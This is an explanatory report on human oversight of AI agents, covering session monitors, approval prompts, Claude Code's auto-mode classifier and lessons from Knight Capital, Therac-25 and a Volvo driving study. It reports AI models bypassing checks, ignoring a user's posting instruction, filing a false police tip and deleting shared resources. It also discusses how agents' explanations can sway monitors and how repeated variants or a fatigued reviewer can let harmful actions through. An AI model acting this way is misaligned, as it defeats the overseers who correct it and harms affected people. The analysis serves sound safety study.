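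Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians missed the first standard in the first block, scoring 81% against the AI's 90%, and missed the second in the later blocks. Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are, so some of the remedy has to lie outside the person overseeing the AI.

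One such remedy is for the hospital or the developer to look for patterns across many patients, but the physician study shows how that could go wrong. A hospital that tracked only the share of recordings the AI called abnormal would have seen 60%, 70%, 60% and 50% in the four blocks. The true share was always 50%, so the AI would have looked best in the last block, when every verdict was wrong. Tracking how often physicians disagreed with the AI would have revealed the collapse in accuracy, but only if they recorded their judgement before they saw the AI's. Judging first may be worth keeping for this data, even though it did not help the physicians who did it.

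Hospitals and companies can also test their reviewers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, advises executives to plant known errors among the outputs, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a human. Planted errors should also counter the vigilance decrement, since reviewers who know about them have something to find. But somebody has to think of each planted error, so a reviewer who catches 95% of them is paying attention but may still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

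### From single actions to whole sessions

Checking actions one at a time misses some harm. An agent may have permission to read a customer list, write summaries and post on a public page. If it does all three in a row, it may publish the customer list, even though each step was allowed.

OpenAI encountered this problem with the internal model that it paused in 2026. In one case the model sought data that other systems had submitted privately, and it bypassed a check in the process. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. It argues that checks on single actions cannot track what hours or days of work will lead to.

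In another case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it followed those instead. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method, and several used it in their own entries. Because publishing results is a normal way to finish such a task, anyone checking that one action would have needed to remember the user's earlier instruction to see the problem.

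OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole session as it unfolds for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects it and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

Monitoring sessions instead of individual actions can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the 10,000 actions belong to 200 sessions of 50 actions each, and five of the sessions contain something harmful. A monitor that flagged 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the others would raise about 4.5 real alarms and 2 false ones a day, which an operator could easily handle. But a 1% false alarm rate is much harder to achieve for a session than for an action, because any of the 50 actions might look suspicious. If a monitor flagged every session in which at least one action set off the earlier 1% alarm, it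 would flag about 40% of the harmless sessions. To do better, a session monitor has to weigh the actions together.

Deciding when to intervene is also difficult. Early in a session there is little evidence of where the work is heading. Later there is more, but by then the agent may have done the damage and it may be too late to intervene.

OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. "Low severity" seems to describe the outcome more than the risk. The test also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it gives little indication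 of how the monitor would do with new ones.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, though it covers only what the company's monitoring could detect. The first version of the monitor interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been tuning it to cut unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection. A better monitor can do both, but if the company only raises the threshold, the monitor will miss more of what it should catch.

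### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

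An Anthropic model made a false murder tip that nobody had asked for during an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of its instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had considered several ways an agent could do harm on a stranger's website, but evidently not a false witness statement.

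A monitor that checked single actions would have had little reason to flag this one, because agents often fill in web forms and the text was short and polite. The harm came from combining an invented memory with a real murder inquiry. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, so a monitor looking for signs of deception might have found none.

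Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company stopped the test process, told the police on 7 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. The police had not noticed the tip before Anthropic called. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

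Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is fair here because the spam filter caught the tip. The police have not explained why it did, and probably nobody designed it with AI-written testimony in mind. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent more than two months on a false lead before anyone could correct it. They would have had nobody to call, because the contact fields were blank.

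Anthropic has since added measures to detect and block such behaviour, and in testing they blocked every case in its report. As with OpenAI's replays, the test covered only failures the company already knew about. Anthropic seems aware of this limitation, as it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. It is also still scanning old transcripts for further cases.

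The US government also responded to the delay. On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Such a rule could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before that, when Anthropic did not know it had anything to report.

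## What the operator has to know to choose a response

An operator who notices a strange output has to work out what it means before choosing a sensible response. This takes what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what a system is doing, understanding what that means, and foreseeing what will happen next. Nick Davidov, whose agent had removed his wife's photographs, perceived the loss at once. But he did not at first understand that a copy survived in iCloud, so he could not have foreseen that it too would disappear after 30 days.

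People tend to lose situation awareness when a machine does the work, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied a navigation task that people carried out with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge. After the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Their loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. The same probably applies to a developer who lets an agent write a program. A developer who only watched has to find out what each file is for after something has gone wrong, instead of knowing it already from writing the code.

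### Acting without a rule

How much an operator needs to know also depends on how familiar the situation is. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three ways of acting in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983). A driver who keeps a car in its lane acts by skill, with hardly any conscious thought. A driver who stops at a red light acts by rule. A driver who finds the road flooded may have neither a habit nor a rule, and has to reason from knowledge of the car, the water and the other roads. In Johnson's teaching slide *Rasmussen*, the steps in this last way of acting are to think up a goal, develop a plan, then try it and see whether it works.

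No rule covers an output nobody anticipated, so the operator has to reason out a response. This is probably the slowest way to respond, because the operator can't rely on practice or a procedure. It also depends most on having the right facts. Under time pressure, an operator may be tempted to apply a familiar rule that doesn't fit.

A better display can spare the operator some of this reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen argue in *Ecological Interface Design* that an interface should not force people to think at a higher level than the task requires. If a request to delete a file also shows which colleague owns it, the operator can recognise the problem at a glance.

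### Five questions about an agent's action

Before responding to an agent's action, the operator needs to know what the action affects, who owns it, what else depends on it, whether anyone authorised the action, and whether anyone can undo it. If the operator can easily undo a deletion, for example, it may be best to let the agent finish and repair the damage later. If the files belong to a colleague, the operator has to ask that colleague first.

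Two examples in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the company's internal incident log, show how little of this an operator may see. In the first, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and developers usually keep some on their own computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

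In the second example, a user said "cancel my job". A job here is a task running on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, chose the one whose name was most similar, and tried to delete it.

An operator asked to approve the first action might see `git push origin --delete login-fix report-v2 old-tests`, and one asked to approve the second might see `kubectl delete job nightly-eval-2`. These commands are examples, but real ones contain much the same information.

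| What the operator needs to know | "Clean up old branches" | "Cancel my job" |
|---|---|---|
| What the action touches | The names of the branches; only someone who knows the command will realise that `origin` means the shared server | The name of one job |
| Whose it is | Not shown; colleagues may have created some of the branches | Not shown; the job may be someone else's |
| Whether the user authorised it | The user asked for a clean-up, but did not say which branches or where | The user asked to cancel a job, but the agent chose which one |
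| Whether anyone can undo it | Not shown; depends on whether somebody still has a copy | Not shown; depends on whether the job saved its progress |
| What else depends on it | Not shown; a colleague may be building on one of the branches | Not shown; other jobs may be waiting for its results |

The request to cancel the job is particularly misleading because it looks complete. It contains a single name, which looks right. If the user had started `nightly-eval-3`, the only visible sign of trouble would be one wrong digit. The user could also easily assume that the agent had found the job by its owner, when it had chosen the job because the names were similar.

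The operator can find most of the missing facts elsewhere. The server stores the author and date of the last change to each branch, and the cluster usually has a record of who started each job. But if checking a branch takes 30 seconds, checking 40 takes 20 minutes, and the user asked the agent to clean up in order to avoid that work.

Whether the user authorised the action is harder to look up, because the answer depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to the code), which did not authorise the agent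 to overwrite the project's shared history.

The user knows what they meant by "old branches" but may not know that a colleague still needs one of them. An operator who oversees an agent for someone else, say in a company's control room, may not know either of these things.

### Why the agent's explanation doesn't settle it

An operator who lacks these facts can reasonably start by asking the agent, since agents do sometimes report what went wrong, as Claude did to William Baude. But an agent's explanation may contain the same mistake as its action. Anthropic describes "honest mistakes" in which an agent treats a shared resource as its own or as something set up for a test. Such an agent will probably say the branch is safe to delete if the operator asks.

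The explanation may also be wrong because an attacker has hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page that it read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. An explanation is therefore not a reliable record of why the agent acted, even when it sounds frank.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier sees, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Otherwise, the company reasons, the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision with a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned". When Anthropic tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its actions as well, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The company suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read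 and leaves more room for the agent's framing.

Withholding information from the classifier also has drawbacks. The classifier cannot distinguish a job name the agent found in the cluster's records from one it made up. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

This test was run on a model, and people may weigh explanations differently. But a person also has to judge whether a fluent justification is true, usually with less patience than a model for long transcripts. It seems sensible for an operator to treat the agent's account as a lead, and to check ownership and consent against records the agent did not write.

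### Seeing the obstacle and not acting

An operator who sees the problem clearly may still fail to act because they expect the machine to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on this at Volvo Cars, the source of the figure of almost 30% that The Straits Times mentions. The researchers put 106 Volvo employees, one at a time, in a car that followed another car around a test track. For 30 minutes the test car steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

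The researchers had programmed the car to brake by itself for the first 30 drivers. For the other 76, it did not intervene, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues had tried to prevent this. All 76 drivers had instructions to supervise the car and got a reminder whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen of them read a short manual on the car's limits, and 5 of those crashed. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and 16 crashed. Of the 30 trained drivers who also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not get them. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from any of the measures, but none came close to preventing all the crashes.

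The drivers who crashed had trusted the car much more, rating its ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, against 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, believing the car would do it. In terms of situation awareness, these drivers perceived the bag but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

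The researchers emphasise drivers' expectations, but where drivers looked also mattered. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. The setting may also have inflated the number of crashes. Two of the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual deliberately chose not to intervene, and some drivers said that hitting the object probably wasn't dangerous in a controlled test. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many drivers would crash on a real road. It is more useful to know that some people will wait for the car to act even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

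Experiencing an earlier failure did not reliably help either. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car had drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before the bag appeared. Six of them did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. This may even have taught them that the car corrects its own mistakes.

People who oversee agents could easily make the same mistake. Someone who has watched an agent do a hundred clean-ups without trouble may see a colleague's branch in the list and assume the agent has a good reason to delete it. Like the half-hour of training, a warning that agents make mistakes may not outweigh a hundred good results.

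### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Operators who misunderstand a fault can make it worse by acting. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software was not AI, but the staff faced an output for which they had no procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reconstructed the events in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

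Knight had just installed new code on its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so any order with that switch set started Power Peg if it reached the missed server.

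Power Peg broke a customer's order into many small ones and originally stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not test Power Peg again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

An early warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system sent a group of employees the first of 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who opened one might have been reassured, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled. To recognise the warning, they would have had to know that the code was still on the server.

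Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts almost as soon as the market opened at 9:30 a.m., but they took much longer to understand the problem. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know it already. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

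The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still had the reused switch set, so these orders started Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but did not estimate how much it added to the loss.

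The order doesn't explain why the team removed the code, but undoing the latest change is a sensible rule when trouble starts right after an update. It was wrong here because only the new code kept the switch from starting Power Peg. The team knew what they had changed but not what depended on it. They were also trying a plan on a live market to see whether it worked, as people do in unfamiliar situations.

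Gaube and colleagues therefore want effective oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI. One way to do this is to choose a response that requires less knowledge. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders from all eight servers without anyone having to know about Power Peg, though it would also have interrupted ordinary customers' orders. Knight had no procedure for making that choice, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

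### Whether overseeing wears away the skill

Diagnosing a fault like Knight's takes expertise, which automation may gradually erode. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator's contribution may be more crucial in more advanced systems.

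Operators get less practice when the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge distinguishes the manual skill needed to take over a process from the cognitive skill needed to diagnose what went wrong. When experienced operators move an industrial process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while inexperienced operators overshoot the target in one direction and then the other. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform more like a beginner.

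Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and sum it up as "Oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge. Over time they become worse at judging the agent's work and approve it more readily. If developers then train the next model on those approvals, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful checking even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop only as a possibility.

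Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied developers who oversee coding agents. These developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made it hard to find and fix even simple problems. Other developers have described approving an agent's steps as stultifying.

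This is good evidence that people check agents too superficially, but weaker evidence that they have lost a skill. A developer who skims code out of boredom may still be able to read it properly when something goes wrong. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a long period of working with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill itself comes mainly from other kinds of work. The closest is a study at several medical centres that found signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies became less skilled after they began using AI. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres could have contributed, and the doctors were using AI to help them examine patients, not overseeing an agent. Another study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That suggests they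 were thinking less about the essay at the time, but it is weak evidence about whether they would later be worse at checking someone else's. Older research on automation, such as the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, measured awareness and reaction to a failure. Both can suffer within a single session without any lasting loss of skill, as with the Volvo drivers, who still knew how to steer.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second, because Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users, which suggests that people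 do learn something about when to step in.

Both sides may be right, because overseeing an agent takes two kinds of knowledge. Working with agents every day probably teaches people how agents tend to go wrong, so an experienced user might think to check whether "old branches" includes those on the shared server. Daily use does not teach them which of those branches a colleague still needs, and a developer who has stopped working on the code may no longer know. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This would help preserve their skill, and an organisation that recorded the results would also see whether that skill was declining.

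## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Coding agents such as Claude Code use an approval gate. The AI model proposes a command, and the program around the model checks it against a list of rules. Reading a project file usually needs no permission. If a command might change something, the program pauses and prompts the user, who can accept the command, accept it and turn off prompts for similar ones, or reject it.

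Approving each action seems to give a person the strongest possible veto over an agent. A command can't do harm until the user approves it, so the user can take as long as they like to decide. Rejecting it takes one keypress and leaves nothing to stop or repair.

The user still has to understand the command, and the prompt rarely helps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, without details such as who owns the files.

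Many users also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

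### What a 93% approval rate shows

When Anthropic introduced an alternative to Claude Code's permission prompts, it reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspected that many users were clicking by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If 5 actions in 10,000 are harmful, as in the earlier example about false alarms, a perfect reviewer would reject only those five and approve 99.95%. Users reject far more than five in 10,000, presumably because they also turn down clumsy or unnecessary commands. To find out whether users are careless, researchers need to know how often they approve harmful actions.

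Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people would refuse a dangerous command when approving an AI agent's actions. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

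The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command while still fresh, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they approved it. They may have seen the prompts as a formality from the start, or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs. People probably look harder when their own files are at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Anthropic also benefits commercially from agents that ask for approval less often.

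Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for any single type was between 21% and 36%, so most developers did not routinely approve everything this way.

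Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may hear of more problems, and the gap remained. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, approved destructive commands without close review less often. This fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

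### Pressing P to proceed

People clicked through machine prompts long before AI agents existed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. When its software detected certain faults, it paused the treatment, and the operator could resume by pressing P for "proceed". In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed too small a dose, when the patient had just received an enormous one. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. The patient died about five months later.

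Operators had good reason to treat the pauses as routine. In their 1993 investigation of the accidents, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe a therapist at another clinic who saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most malfunctions posed no danger to patients, so pressing P was nearly always right, and the operator could not tell from the message "Malfunction 54" that this one was dangerous. The manufacturer had also left out hardware safety devices that earlier models had, so little prevented a wrong keypress from harming the patient.

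A coding agent that asks for approval of every command shows the same prompt whether or not anything is wrong. In this respect its prompt is less informative than the Therac-25's, which appeared when the machine paused because it had detected a fault.

### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

Many experienced users stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. As mentioned earlier, interruptions also rose over a similar span of experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

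The survey of developers gives some support to Anthropic's view that experienced users still supervise agents, but differently than before. Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The figures could also mean that experienced users supervise less. A turn can contain many actions, so interrupting 9% of turns may involve much less checking than it sounds. A user who rejects 7% of prompts would reject at least one in 14% of turns with two prompts (1 − 0.93²) and in 52% of turns with ten (1 − 0.93^10). The comparison is rough, because the 93% approval rate covers users of all experience levels and people may reject several prompts in a row for the same reason. Still, it suggests that interruptions replace only part of the checking that users give up.

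Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context. The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), followed by users already having enough help or wanting to do the next step themselves (7% each). Stopping Claude from doing damage was not among the common reasons. Developers in the survey who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards.

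Anthropic found something similar among customers who build their own agents on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and the company regards both figures as upper limits. Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

Supervising less can be sensible if the agent has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. The February study is therefore fairly good evidence that experienced users keep steering the work, but much weaker evidence on whether they would catch a dangerous command.

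Claude Code also paused on its own to request clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. The gap widened as tasks got harder. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. Anthropic counts such stops as a form of oversight but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Asking about fewer actions

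If prompts use up attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a mathematical model of this. A guard, meaning software that scores how risky each action looks, lets some actions through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, each further review makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, down to a floor of 20%:

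*reliability at review number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard sends all 100 to the reviewer, the reviewer's average reliability is 56%, so they catch 2.8 of the five. If the guard sends only 40, including four of the dangerous ones, average reliability is 94% and the reviewer catches 3.8. The reviewer catches more in the second case, despite never seeing one of the dangerous actions, because they are more alert when checking the other four.

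The benefit depends on how well the guard separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. If it picked the 40 actions at random, they would include only two dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would catch 1.9 of those two. In that case, it would be better to ask the reviewer about every action, since even an exhausted reviewer catches some of the dangerous ones.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions labelled by hand, for three levels of capacity.

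| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share of actions for a real gate to ask about is probably far lower than 64%. Turan chose the 125 actions to be difficult, and 83 of them (66%) count as dangerous, whereas almost all actions in ordinary use are harmless. "Dangerous" is also partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87.

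An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sought approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sought approval for 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until about 100 harmless actions.

These results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed how fatigue sets in, and acknowledges that the main result, that asking about everything is worse than asking about less, follows directly from this assumption. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but only about 17% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command early in a session. If real reviewers are like those testers, asking less often would help, but they would still miss most of the dangerous actions they were shown.

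Amazon has criticised universal approval on similar grounds. Its cloud-computing arm, AWS, warns in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its 2026 advice to a US government standards body, that constant requests lead people to approve by reflex, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". AWS would keep human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as payments or changes to valuable live data. It would have organisations record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and give the agent more freedom for a particular kind of work only once the record supports it.

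AWS sells tools for controlling agents, so its advice favours its products, but its argument about liability still holds. A company that asks an employee to approve 500 commands a day gains someone to blame but little safety. In December 2026, Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, described its approach as keeping people "on the loop", with managers deciding in advance what agents may do, according to Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*. This saves attention but does little about outputs the managers did not foresee.

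### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic uses a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. In this mode, the agent can read files without approval. It can also edit files within the project, because users can review and reverse those edits. The classifier judges most other actions, first with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then with longer reasoning about only the actions that the check flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

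Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and it blocked 0.4% of them. This rate is tolerable because after a false alarm the agent can usually just try again, without taking up a person's time. False alarms therefore matter much less here than they do for a human operator, who can be overwhelmed by them.

The classifier's misses are more worrying. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and the classifier let nine of them (17%) through. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the August comparison, the classifier did much better than the 1,053 testers.

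| Who decided | What they judged | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. Judging by the testers, such people may be rare, at least when the work isn't their own.

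Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, nobody assigned users to a mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

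An outside test found a smaller benefit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with other companies' models on programming tasks designed to invite harm. With the gate, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without it. One reason is that a classifier evaluates a command's text, which may not show what the code it starts will do. Auto mode might do better with the models Anthropic built it for, and the researchers were comparing it with a rival system of their own.

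In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks.

Claude Code's auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If Claude Code is running without an interface, and so has nobody to ask, it ends the process instead. This safeguard reacts only to actions that the classifier has recognised as dangerous. If an agent kept proposing harmful variants of the same action, and the classifier missed each with a probability of 17%, at least one would get through before the third block 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real risk may be lower, because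 Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block and the classifier might well recognise a variant of something it has just stopped.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The person therefore has fewer actions to approve but also sees less of the work, and may know little about it when the classifier returns it to them.

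For changes to important live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. People may do this better when they are judging more than a single command. Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejections may be over matters of taste, but users are evidently reading the plans.

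## Having the authority to stop a system and being able to use it

Users of a coding agent have full authority to reject a command, but 86% of Anthropic's paid testers still approved a clearly dangerous one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe what a person needs besides authority. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and conclude that to be effective, an overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

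To prevent harm, a person needs an available action that can avert it. They have to know that harm is coming and which action would help, be able to carry it out, and want to do so. Someone can have formal authority to stop a system without meeting any of these conditions.

### Four ways a veto can be empty

People have causal power if what they do makes a relevant difference. How much they need depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking and report the fault to its maker. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a right to object in a workplace where everyone ignores objections by default. Summer Yue's instruction that her agent should confirm before acting turned out to be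 a pseudo-option. A real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is not a pseudo-option. An operator who says they had no way to stop the line may mean only that stopping it would have been expensive.

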